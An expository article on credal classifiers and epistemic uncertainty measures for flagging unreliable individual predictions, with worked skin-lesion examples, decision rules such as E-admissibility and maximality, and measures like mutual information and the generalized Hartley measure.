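# Credal classifiers and epistemic uncertainty measures as ways to flag unreliable predictions

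## Why individual predictions need a flag

A classifier is a computer program that uses the measurements describing a case, called its features, to assign the case to one of a fixed list of classes. People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. Accuracy is an average over many cases, so it doesn't measure the reliability of a single prediction, meaning how far a user can trust that prediction to be correct. Researchers have developed several ways to score individual predictions for reliability or attach warnings to them. Two of these, credal classifiers and epistemic uncertainty measures, compare the predictions of many plausible models instead of relying on one.

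*Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) motivates its work with the example of a classifier that is 99% accurate. In a high-risk application, the user also wants to know whether the current prediction belongs to the other 1%. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same point about a patient, who cares much more about how reliable her own test result is than about how reliable the test is on average.

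DERM is a program that assesses images of skin lesions for cancer. Philpott (2024), in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool*, describes a review of more than 33,500 patients of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). DERM's negative predictive value (the share of all-clears that are correct) was 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients face to face. Two in every thousand patients with an all-clear from DERM therefore have the disease, and the figure doesn't identify them. It matters which all-clears are wrong because a dermatologist reviews the lesions that DERM labels cancerous or pre-cancerous, but NHS England expects the program to discharge around 30% of cases from the urgent pathway (*AI based skin lesion analysis technology*).

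Accuracy can mislead even more than that. 6% of urgent skin referrals prove to be skin cancer, according to *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS on new technologies. A program that labelled every referred lesion harmless would be 94% accurate but miss every cancer.

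NICE attached a kind of warning to DERM. In *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, the company's founder, Daly, explains that patients with the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale should see a dermatologist after the DERM assessment while the NHS gathers more evidence. This rule flags everyone in that group alike and does not flag doubtful cases outside it.

### From probabilities to a predicted class

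A probabilistic classifier works in two steps. It gives each class a probability, and then it predicts the class with the highest one. This most-probable-class rule produces the fewest errors if the probabilities are right. (A clinic that fears a missed melanoma more than a needless appointment would want a different rule, but the literature on flags mostly assumes this one.)

The probabilities come in two forms. Write c for a class and f for a set of features. The joint probability p(c, f) is the probability that a randomly chosen case has both the class c and the features f. The conditional probability p(c | f) is the probability of class c among the cases that have features f. Dividing converts one into the other:

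p(c | f) = p(c, f) / p(f),

where p(f) is the sum of the joint probabilities p(c, f) over all classes. Take an invented clinic that records one feature, the border of the lesion, and where 6% of lesions are malignant:

| Joint probability | Irregular border | Regular border |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Benign | 0.03 | 0.91 |

For a lesion with an irregular border, p(f) is 0.08. The conditional probabilities are 0.05/0.08 = 0.625 for malignant and 0.375 for benign, so the classifier predicts malignant. Dividing both joint probabilities by the same p(f) doesn't change which is larger, so joint and conditional probabilities always give the same prediction.

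Conditional and joint probabilities give different margins, where the margin is the difference between the probability of the predicted class and that of the next most probable class. Here the conditional margin is 0.25 and the joint margin is 0.02. If irregular borders were ten times rarer, with the same proportion malignant, the conditional margin would stay at 0.25 but the joint margin would fall to 0.002, because the joint margin also depends on how common the features are. Generative classifiers learn the joint probabilities and derive the conditional ones from them, while discriminative classifiers learn only the conditional ones.

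The classification rule returns a class even when the margin is thin. In the interview study *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist objected that the software always provides an answer, and other physicians had the same worry about cases where they themselves would remain uncertain.

### Three distributions and two kinds of uncertainty

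The obvious way to flag unreliable predictions is to use their conditional probabilities, trusting a prediction at 0.99 and doubting one at 0.6. Whether this works depends on where the probabilities come from, which requires distinguishing three distributions.

- The **learned distribution** is the one inside the classifier after training, such as the table above.
- The **training distribution** is the one that produced the training data.
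- The **test distribution** is the one that produces the new cases.

Users can inspect only the learned distribution. They know the other two through samples, and often have no labelled sample of the new cases.

Suppose first that the learned distribution equals the test distribution. The classifier will still make mistakes, because 37.5% of the lesions with irregular borders are benign and it will classify all of them as malignant. These mistakes come from aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty about the class that remains even if the true probabilities are known. The obvious flag, one minus the probability of the predicted class, is perfect in this ideal case because it is exactly the probability of an error, as Detavernier and De Bock point out.

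In practice, the learned distribution differs from the test distribution. Uncertainty about the true probabilities is called epistemic uncertainty, and Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, trace it to three sources. First, the classifier may rest on a false modelling assumption. Naive Bayes, for instance, assumes that features are independent within each class, which is rarely true of a lesion's colour and border. Second, the training data may be too few or unrepresentative. Both problems make the learned distribution differ from the training distribution. The third source is distribution shift, where the training distribution differs from the test distribution, as when a hospital adopts a classifier trained on another hospital's patients.

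Distribution shift is difficult to handle because even a classifier that has learned the training distribution perfectly has no information about how much a new hospital's patients differ from it. Only labelled cases from the new hospital would help, not more data from the old one.

If the learned distribution is wrong, a flag based on the model's confidence is wrong too, because that confidence is computed from the distribution. In two examples from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, the image-recognition network EfficientNet wrongly labelled one photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% certainty and another "stone wall" with 87.63%.

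The common definition of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible is a useful first approximation, but it has two problems. First, Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the split depends on how the problem is set up. Two classes that overlap when the classifier uses one feature may separate completely when it uses two. Adding the feature removes aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model needs more data. Second, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much data is drawn from the distribution in use, although a single observation from another source would remove it.

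It is safer to define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the true probabilities than by what would reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, notes in passing that someone who knew the class probabilities for a case exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several classes remained possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms in different ways and that two terms cannot cover all the concepts the field needs.

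### What one probability leaves out

A classifier that reports 50% malignant and 50% benign may have ample evidence or none. A common way to estimate a probability from data shows how this happens. To avoid zeros, the naive Bayes classifier in Detavernier and De Bock adds a small constant to every count. With a constant of 1 and two classes, the estimated probability of malignancy is

(malignant cases + 1) / (all cases + 2).

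If the clinic has seen 1,000 lesions of a certain type and 500 were malignant, the estimated probability of malignancy is 501/1002, or one half. If it has seen no lesions of that type, the estimate is also one half. Because the first estimate is based on far more evidence, one more malignant lesion moves it only to 502/1003, about 0.5005, but moves the second to 2/3.

Averaging over many models does not separate known chances from unknown ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin that is certainly fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so that every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average probability of heads is one half in both cases. They quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote that not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal are "two quite different states of knowledge".

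A Bayesian can fairly reply that someone who must choose now will choose the same way in either state. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced choices but answer that many choices are not forced. A clinic, for example, can refuse to decide, postpone the decision, or collect the missing information. For those purposes, it matters what a probability is based on, and recording that requires a richer representation than one probability per class.

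The two usual remedies are credal sets and second-order distributions. A credal set is a set of probability distributions all treated as plausible. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual definition and requires the set to be closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over probability distributions, so it also represents how plausible each candidate is.

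With two classes, the possible probabilities of malignancy form a line from 0 to 1. A credal set is an interval on that line. Its ends, the lower and upper probabilities, are the smallest and largest values that any distribution in the set gives to malignancy. The interval would be short and centred on 0.5 for the clinic with 1,000 lesions, and could cover the whole line for the clinic with none. A second-order distribution is a curve above the line. If the curve starts flat, then after 1,000 lesions it is a narrow peak with about 95% of its area between 0.47 and 0.53. With no lesions it is still flat.

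Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, build a credal set and a second-order distribution from the same predictions. One of their methods uses a deep ensemble of five neural networks that differ only in their random starting points. Suppose the networks estimate the probability that a lesion is malignant as 0.42, 0.47, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.61. The credal set keeps the interval from the lowest value to the highest, 0.42 to 0.61. The second-order distribution keeps all five values and gives each a weight of one fifth. The ensemble's ordinary forecast is the average, 0.51, which discards the spread.

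Researchers have long disagreed about whether sets or probability distributions represent ignorance better. The argument for sets is that adding a candidate takes nothing away from the others, whereas probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one candidate's probability lowers another's. Even a uniform distribution, meant to express ignorance about one quantity, can commit its user to an opinion about a related one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a cube of unknown size. If every side length between 1 and 2 is equally probable, the volume has a 50% chance of being below about 3.4, which is roughly the lowest third of the possible range from 1 to 8.

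Unlike an interval, a curve records which candidates are more plausible, but there is no agreement on how to measure uncertainty from it. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a curve with only two spikes, one at 0 and one at 1, which means that the lesion is either certainly benign or certainly malignant, but nobody knows which. Epistemic uncertainty is then as high as possible if it means disagreement between the candidates, but close to its lowest if it means how many candidates are left, since only two remain.

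### Scoring a flag

Nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers test flags indirectly, by checking whether the flagged predictions are wrong. The standard tool is the accuracy-rejection curve. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) introduced it for medical classifiers that may decline to answer. Researchers remove predictions in order from least to most trusted and, after each removal, compute the accuracy on those that remain.

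For example, a classifier might make ten predictions, eight right and two wrong. Flag A ranks the wrong ones first and third for removal, and flag B ranks them second and sixth.

| Predictions removed | Accuracy on the rest, flag A | Accuracy on the rest, flag B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 1 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| 2 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| 3 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
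| 4 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 6 to 9 | 1.00 each time | 1.00 each time |

Both curves start at 0.80, the classifier's accuracy before any predictions are removed. Removing a wrong prediction raises the curve, and removing a correct one lowers it unless all the remaining predictions are correct. Nadeem and colleagues set the accuracy to 1 at the end of the curve, where no predictions are left. Removing predictions at random would, on average, give a flat line at 0.80.

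The area under the curve, AU-ARC, summarizes it in one number, which Detavernier and De Bock compute as the average accuracy over all rejection rates. Over the ten rows from 0 to 9 removals, flag A scores 0.956 and flag B scores 0.894. A flag that put both errors first would score 0.969, the maximum for this classifier, and one that put them last would score 0.514. AU-ARC has weaknesses that matter when differences are small, but it measures what a flag should get right, the order in which predictions are rejected.

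The curve also shows that a more accurate classifier can be worse at singling out its errors. In one of the synthetic tests by Nadeem and colleagues, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate on all cases and a random forest 85%, but the random forest did better once each could reject half of the cases.

A credal classifier flags a prediction when the plausible models predict different classes. An epistemic uncertainty measure quantifies how much those models' probabilities differ, even when they all predict the same class.

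## What a credal classifier reports

A credal classifier uses the features of a case to form a credal set, compares the classes under the distributions in that set using a decision rule, and returns every class that the rule does not eliminate. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, call the output determinate if it contains one class and indeterminate if it contains more. An indeterminate output flags the prediction as unreliable.

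The credal set from the previous section's ensemble of five networks gives malignant a probability between 0.42 and 0.61. Some distributions in the set favour benign and others favour malignant, so the classifier returns both classes. If all five networks had given malignant a probability above 0.5, it would have returned malignant alone. With two classes, the output depends only on where the interval lies relative to 0.5, but with three or more it also depends on the decision rule.

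### Three decision rules

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares rules for choosing among options when it is unclear which distribution is right. In classification, the options are the classes. If a correct prediction is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected gain from predicting a class is simply the probability of that class. Three of the rules then work as follows:

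- E-admissibility keeps a class if it is the most probable class, alone or tied, under at least one distribution in the credal set.
- Maximality eliminates a class only if a single rival is more probable under every distribution in the set.
- Interval dominance eliminates a class only if the lower probability of some rival is above the upper probability of the class.

Under E-admissibility, a credal classifier reports every class that at least one plausible model predicts. *Robustness Quantification using imprecise probabilities to assess the reliability of probabilistic classifiers* (De Bock, 2025) defines credal classifiers this way.

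The rules differ in how many classes they eliminate. If a class is the most probable under some distribution in the credal set, no other class can be more probable than it under every distribution, so every E-admissible class is also maximal. If the lower probability of one class is above the upper probability of another, the first is more probable than the second under every distribution, so interval dominance never eliminates a class that maximality keeps.

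E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two classes, but not when there are three. Suppose one model gives classes a, b and c the probabilities (0.65, 0.30, 0.05) and another gives them (0.05, 0.30, 0.65). The credal set is the convex hull of the two, meaning the smallest convex set that contains both, and it consists of all their mixtures. Five of them are:

| Weight on the first model | a | b | c | Most probable |
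|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | a |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | a |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | a and c |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | c |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | c |

Class b is not E-admissible because it is never the most probable class. Its probability is always 0.30, and a and c share the other 0.70, so one of them always has at least 0.35. But b is maximal, because neither a nor c is more probable than b across the whole set. The probability of a falls to 0.05 at one end of the set, and the probability of c falls to 0.05 at the other. E-admissibility therefore returns a and c, while maximality returns all three classes.

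Troffaes gives an argument for E-admissibility in such cases. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between a and c will be right with probability 0.35, whichever distribution in the set is true. Someone who predicts b will be right with probability 0.30. The coin toss is therefore better than b under every distribution in the set, even though neither a nor c alone is. Troffaes's own example is a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens. No single rival bet is always better, but choosing at random between two of them, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, has an expected payoff of 2.40 whatever happens.

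### Why the choice of rule rarely matters for the flag

Detavernier and De Bock (2026) point out in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* that a credal classifier's output is indeterminate under E-admissibility exactly when it is indeterminate under maximality, although the two criteria can return different sets of classes.

If only class a is E-admissible, then a is the single most probable class under every distribution in the set, so no other class is maximal. Conversely, if only a is maximal, then no other class can be E-admissible, because every E-admissible class is maximal. At least one class must be E-admissible, since every distribution has a most probable class, so that class is a.

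Either way, the output is determinate exactly when the predicted class ĉ satisfies

p(ĉ | f) > p(c | f) for every rival c and every distribution p in the credal set.

Detavernier and De Bock write the condition with joint probabilities, which always put the classes in the same order as conditional ones.

Interval dominance can flag a prediction that E-admissibility and maximality do not. Take the models (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) for classes a, b and c. Class a is the most probable in both models, and therefore in every mixture of them, so E-admissibility and maximality return only a. Interval dominance also keeps b, because the lower probability of a (0.40) is below the upper probability of b (0.45), even though these two values come from different models.

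The advantage of interval dominance is speed. By Troffaes's count, it takes 2n lower and upper expectations to compare n options, while maximality takes n² − n, so ten classes require 20 and 90 respectively. E-admissibility requires solving an optimization problem for each class, and Detavernier and De Bock note that credal classifiers typically use maximality because it is easier to compute. Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first to narrow the options, since it never eliminates one that a stricter rule would keep.

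### Why an ensemble's votes are not enough

If only the flag is needed and the credal set is the convex hull of an ensemble's predictions, it is enough to check each member's most probable class, its vote. The output is determinate if the vote is unanimous and indeterminate if it is split. This is because the gap between two classes in a mixture is a weighted average of the gaps in the members, so if class a is ahead of class b in every member, it is ahead in every mixture. González-García and colleagues use the same linearity to compute lower and upper probabilities from the members alone.

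A class can belong in the output even if no model votes for it. For example, two models that give classes a, b and c the probabilities (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.40, 0.55) vote for a and c. Averaging them equally, as ensembles usually do, gives (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), so the ensemble predicts b. Class b is the most probable whenever the weight on the first model is between 0.3 and 0.7, so E-admissibility returns all three classes, while a list of votes would omit b.

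The earlier pair of models, in which b had a probability of 0.30, also voted for a and c, but b was not E-admissible there. The votes are the same in both cases, so no way of counting them can distinguish the two.

We can count the average model among the plausible ones, even though nobody trained it, because a user may not know which of the two models is right. If she gives each of them a 50% chance, her own probability is 0.40 for b and 0.30 each for a and c, so she should choose b.

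### The naive credal classifier

The examples so far started from a ready-made set of models, whereas the naive credal classifier derives its set from the training data. Zaffalon designed it to be reliable on small or incomplete data sets (*Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier*, 2001).

A Bayesian classifier such as naive Bayes needs a prior, an assumption about the probabilities made before seeing the data. When data are scarce, the predicted class can depend on which prior the user chose. The naive credal classifier addresses this weakness by applying naive Bayes with a set of priors. It then uses maximality, a rule that eliminates a class only if one other class is more probable under every prior in the set.

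The set of priors comes from the imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley introduced in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996). Walley's standard problem is to predict the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. A Dirichlet distribution is a common prior for such problems, and it has the same effect as adding some imaginary observations to the real ones. The number s is how many imaginary observations there are, and t(c) is the share of them that belong to class c. If n(c) of n real observations belong to class c, the probability that the next one does is

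(n(c) + s·t(c)) / (n + s).

An ordinary Bayesian analysis chooses one value for each t(c). Walley fixes s but allows every possible division of the imaginary observations among the classes. Letting t(c) go from 0 to 1 gives the lower and upper probabilities of the class:

n(c) / (n + s) and (n(c) + s) / (n + s).

Before any data arrive, this interval runs from 0 to 1, which represents ignorance about the classes rather than a belief that they are equally likely. Its width is s/(n + s), so it narrows as data accumulate. With s = 1, the width is about 0.09 after ten observations and 0.001 after a thousand.

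Walley also wanted the answer not to depend on how the analyst divides the possibilities. Suppose six of ten lesions were malignant. Adding 1 to each count, as in the previous section, gives malignancy a probability of 7/12, or 0.58. If the analyst splits the benign lesions into moles and warts, there are three classes and the estimate drops to 7/13, or 0.54, although no one has learned anything new about malignancy. Walley's interval with s = 1 runs from 6/11 to 7/11 however many classes the analyst splits the benign lesions into.

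#### When two counts are far enough apart

With two classes and no features, there is a simple rule for when the output is determinate. Let the larger count be n₁ and the smaller n₂. The larger class wins under every prior if it wins under the least favourable one, which puts all s imaginary observations in the smaller class. That requires

n₁ / (n + s) > (n₂ + s) / (n + s), or n₁ − n₂ > s.

The output is therefore determinate only if the larger count exceeds the smaller by more than s. For six malignant and four benign lesions:

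| | Malignant | Benign | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 6/11 to 7/11 (0.55 to 0.64) | 4/11 to 5/11 (0.36 to 0.45) | malignant |
| s = 3 | 6/13 to 9/13 (0.46 to 0.69) | 4/13 to 7/13 (0.31 to 0.54) | malignant, benign |

Both rows use the same data, so the flag depends on s. Corani and Zaffalon cite Walley's arguments for a value between 1 and 2 and use 1 in their experiments, but you cannot tell from the counts which value is right.

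#### Adding features

Naive Bayes scores a class by multiplying its frequency by the frequency of each observed feature value within the class. The naive credal classifier adds the imaginary observations to the counts behind all of these frequencies at once.

Suppose a clinic has records of five malignant and five benign lesions. Three of the malignant lesions and two of the benign ones have an irregular border, and the counts for dark colour are the same. A new lesion has both features. With the raw counts, malignant scores 5 × 3/5 × 3/5 = 1.8 and benign scores 5 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.8.

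With s = 1, the prior least favourable to malignant adds one imaginary benign lesion with an irregular border and a dark colour. The benign score rises to 6 × 3/6 × 3/6 = 1.5, which is still below the malignant score of 1.8, so the classifier returns malignant alone. With s = 2, the prior adds two such lesions and the benign score becomes 7 × 4/7 × 4/7, about 2.3. Benign now scores higher under this prior and malignant scores higher under others, so the classifier returns both.

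The least favourable prior is sometimes harder to guess. For each pair of classes, Corani and Zaffalon find it by minimizing a convex function of one variable, which a computer can do quickly and exactly.

The method handles zero counts awkwardly. If no malignant lesion in the training data was blue, some priors in the set put the probability of blue among malignant lesions arbitrarily close to zero. Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities of the features, so this one factor can pull the whole malignant score towards zero. Corani and Zaffalon's formula implies that malignant then cannot eliminate benign, even if the clinic has seen hundreds of malignant lesions and every other feature of the new lesion points to malignancy.

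Missing values can also make the output indeterminate. Corani and Zaffalon's version lets the user state which features have values missing by chance. For the other features, the classifier considers every value the missing entry could have had, and a class is ruled out only if another is more probable for all of those values and all the priors. They acknowledge that this can be too cautious, since it allows for the worst possible reason for the missing value.

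### Neural networks that produce intervals

Many credal neural networks from 2024 to 2026 produce a probability interval for each class. The credal set, or set of plausible distributions, then contains every distribution whose class probabilities all lie within their intervals. Researchers call this a box credal set.

An ordinary classification network computes one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), instead give the network two outputs per class: a midpoint m and a half-width h, which cannot be negative. The score of a class then ranges from m − h to m + h. A modified softmax combines the low end of that range with the midpoints of the other classes:

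lower probability of class i = exp(mᵢ − hᵢ) / (exp(mᵢ − hᵢ) + sum of exp(mₖ) over the other classes k).

The upper probability uses mᵢ + hᵢ in place of mᵢ − hᵢ. For two classes with midpoints of 1 and 0 and half-widths of 0.5, the probability intervals are 0.62 to 0.82 and 0.18 to 0.38. The lower probabilities always add up to at most 1 and the upper ones to at least 1, so at least one distribution fits inside the intervals.

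Training such a network is harder than designing it, because the training data contain the correct class of each example but no correct interval. Wang and colleagues use a loss function with two parts. The first raises the upper probability of the correct class on all training examples. The second raises the lower probability of the correct class, but only on the hardest examples in each batch, which stand in for unfamiliar cases that might appear after a distribution shift. The designer chooses what fraction of the batch counts as hard, from one half to just under the whole. As the fraction approaches 1, the intervals narrow, and at 1 they become single values. Like s in the imprecise Dirichlet model, this setting affects how often the classifier flags a prediction.

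The full method trains several of these networks and averages their intervals, which can hide disagreement between them. If one network gives malignancy a probability of 0.80 to 0.90 and another gives it 0.30 to 0.40, the averaged interval is 0.55 to 0.65. Malignant is the more likely class throughout the averaged interval, although benign is more likely throughout the second network's interval.

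Other methods obtain the intervals differently. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses the lowest and highest probabilities that an ensemble's members give each class. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), start the same way, then train a single network to reproduce the result, which takes less compute than running the whole ensemble on every new case. For C classes, their network has 2C + 1 outputs: a probability for each class, the length of each interval, and one number that fixes where the probabilities lie within their intervals. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) derives intervals from the range of predictions that plausible parameter values produce. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, include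 a method that lets one network's class probabilities vary by a limited amount. They choose that amount by comparison with a larger credal model on separate data.

#### What the intervals leave out

Replacing an ensemble with intervals discards information about how the class probabilities vary together. For example, if two models give classes *a*, *b* and *c* the probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), both models and all their mixtures rank *a* above *b*. The intervals are 0.40 to 0.50 for *a*, 0.30 to 0.45 for *b* and 0.05 to 0.30 for *c*. They also allow the distribution (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), which ranks *b* above *a*. A credal classifier therefore returns only *a* if it uses the set of mixtures (the ensemble's convex hull), but returns both *a* and *b* if it uses the intervals.

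*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that the box always contains the convex hull and that the two are identical when there are two classes. Enlarging a credal set can add classes to the output but cannot remove any, so the box flags every disagreement that the hull would flag. It can also flag a prediction on which every member of the ensemble agreed.

Many of these networks return a single class rather than a set. Credal deep ensembles predict the class with the highest lower probability or the one with the highest upper probability. Troffaes observes that rules of this kind usually select a single option even under complete ignorance. The distilled network predicts the most probable class under one representative distribution from the credal set. For the two models that predicted a and c, that distribution is (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), so a perfectly distilled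 network would predict b, and its prediction would not show that its teachers' predictions differed. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) lets the user choose between a single output and a set of outputs with a probability guarantee.

A network can therefore have a credal set without being a credal classifier. To make it one, the user has to apply a rule such as E-admissibility or maximality to the set. Most work on credal networks instead measures the set's spread with a number and uses that number to flag unreliable predictions.

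### What an indeterminate output means

Under E-admissibility, an indeterminate output means that distributions in the credal set favour different classes, or that at least one distribution has a tie for first place. It also narrows the options when there are many classes. A program that distinguishes ten skin conditions and returns two has ruled out eight, which may be enough for a doctor to choose the next test.

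The output does not rank the classes that remain. Corani and Zaffalon describe them as incomparable, meaning the model gives no basis for preferring one to another. To choose a single class, a user has to add something, such as a preferred prior or a judgement of how serious each kind of error would be.

The output also does not show how serious the disagreement is. The classifier returns both classes whether the interval for malignancy is 0.49 to 0.95, where nearly all of the plausible distributions favour malignant, or 0.05 to 0.95, where they are split evenly. The flag does not rank predictions within the flagged or unflagged group, so a clinic that can review only 50 of 200 flagged lesions cannot use it to choose which 50. An accuracy-rejection curve also requires this ranking.

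Neither a determinate nor an indeterminate output gives the probability that a prediction is wrong. Corani and Zaffalon found that naive Bayes was less accurate on the indeterminate cases in every data set they tried, but this result is about groups of cases rather than individual predictions. Suppose a clinic has seen 501 malignant and 499 benign lesions of one type. With s = 1, the output for the next lesion is determinate because the counts differ by more than 1, yet a prediction of malignant will be wrong about half the time. Suppose another clinic has seen a single lesion of a different type, which was malignant, and that 99% of such lesions are in fact malignant. The output for the next one is indeterminate because the counts differ by exactly 1, although a prediction of malignant would be wrong only 1% of the time.

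## What an epistemic uncertainty measure reports

An epistemic uncertainty measure turns a credal set or a second-order distribution into one number that indicates how spread out the plausible probabilities are. Unlike the output of a credal classifier, this number can be used to rank predictions.

### Measures for second-order distributions

The most common measure uses Shannon entropy, which expresses how evenly a distribution p divides its probability among the classes:

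H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where Σ means the sum over all classes c. With two classes, entropy is 0 bits when one class is certain, 0.29 bits when the probabilities are 95% and 5%, and 1 bit, its maximum, when they are equal.

Suppose an ensemble has M members that predict the distributions p₁ to p_M, and their average is p̄. The mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy:

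I = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M.

Researchers usually call H(p̄) the total uncertainty, the average entropy the aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference the epistemic uncertainty. The difference is never negative, because an average of distributions has at least the average of their entropies. (Detavernier and De Bock print the two terms in the opposite order in their 2025 paper, which would make the measure negative.)

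The ensemble of five networks from the first section gave malignancy the probabilities 0.42, 0.47, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.61. Their average, 0.51, has an entropy of 0.9997 bits. The five individual entropies average 0.987 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.012 bits. By this measure, nearly all the uncertainty about the lesion is aleatoric.

The mutual information is the average amount by which the entropy of the class would fall if we learned which network was right, here 0.012 bits. For a Bayesian model, the formula is the same, but the average is taken over the posterior, the second-order distribution obtained from the data. For a single classifier, such as naive Bayes, Detavernier and De Bock create an ensemble by drawing ten new data sets from the training data, with replacement, and training a classifier on each.

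Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, use variance instead of entropy. They compute how much the probability of each class varies across the second-order distribution and add up the results:

V = Σ Var(p(c)).

Variance splits into parts just as entropy does. For each class,

p̄(c)(1 − p̄(c)) = average of p(c)(1 − p(c)) + Var(p(c)),

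where the left side is the total uncertainty and the right side is the aleatoric part plus the epistemic part. For malignancy in the ensemble of five, this gives 0.2499 = 0.2456 + 0.0043. Benign has the same variance, so V is 0.0086.

The uncertainty figures for each class can be useful even before they are combined. In one scan that Sale and colleagues show, an ensemble had negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask experts to label more examples of those two diseases. With only a single overall figure, it would not know which labels to collect.

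### Measures for credal sets

Uncertainty measures for credal sets compare extremes rather than averaging over the set's members, because a credal set contains no information about how plausible each member is.

The **entropy gap** is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of any distribution in the set:

gap = max H(p) − min H(p).

The measure is easy to compute with two classes. The highest entropy is 1 bit if the probability interval contains 0.5, and otherwise it is the entropy at the end nearer to 0.5. The lowest entropy is the entropy at the end farther from 0.5. González-García and colleagues point out that with more classes, finding the highest entropy requires an iterative solver for every prediction.

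The **generalized Hartley measure** starts from a simpler problem, in which a person knows which classes are possible but has no probabilities. The engineer Ralph Hartley measured that kind of uncertainty in 1928 by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. The generalized version is a weighted sum of such logarithms:

GH = Σ m(A) log₂|A|.

Here A runs over every non-empty set of classes, and |A| is the number of classes in A. The weight m(A) is the lower probability of A minus the weights of all smaller sets inside A. Roughly, m(A) is the probability that the credal set assigns to A as a whole, without dividing that probability among smaller sets.

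For the interval from 0.42 to 0.61, malignant has a weight of 0.42 and benign a weight of 0.39. The remaining 0.19 belongs to the pair, because the credal set doesn't settle how to divide it. Single classes contribute nothing, since log₂ 1 = 0, and log₂ 2 = 1, so the measure is 0.19, the width of the interval. (With three or more classes some weights can be negative, and then they are no longer shares of probability.)

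**Maximum mean imprecision**, or MMI, comes from Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*. In the version they use for classification, it is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event:

MMI = max over A of [upper probability of A − lower probability of A].

An event can be one class or several, such as "mole or wart". In the general version, the user can replace events with functions that assign each class a number, and the measure compares the highest and lowest expected values of those functions.

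Searching over events takes a lot of computation because K classes form 2ᴷ events, which is 1,024 for ten classes and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Chau and colleagues therefore also offer an upper bound, 1 minus the sum of the classes' lower probabilities, which needs only one number per class. The bound can be loose. Suppose three models give classes a, b and c the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Every class's lower probability is 0, so the bound is 1, but the largest gap for any event is 0.5.

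The newest of the four is **half the maximal total-variation diameter**, which González-García and colleagues proposed in 2026. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, which equals half the sum of the differences class by class. The measure finds the two distributions in the set that are farthest apart and halves their distance:

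EU = ½ max TV(p, q) = ¼ max Σ |p(c) − q(c)|.

If the credal set consists of all mixtures of an ensemble's predictions, the two distributions farthest apart are always ensemble members, so an ensemble of five requires comparing only ten pairs, even with a hundred classes. González-García and colleagues acknowledge that a single badly calibrated member can determine the result, because the measure relies on extremes.

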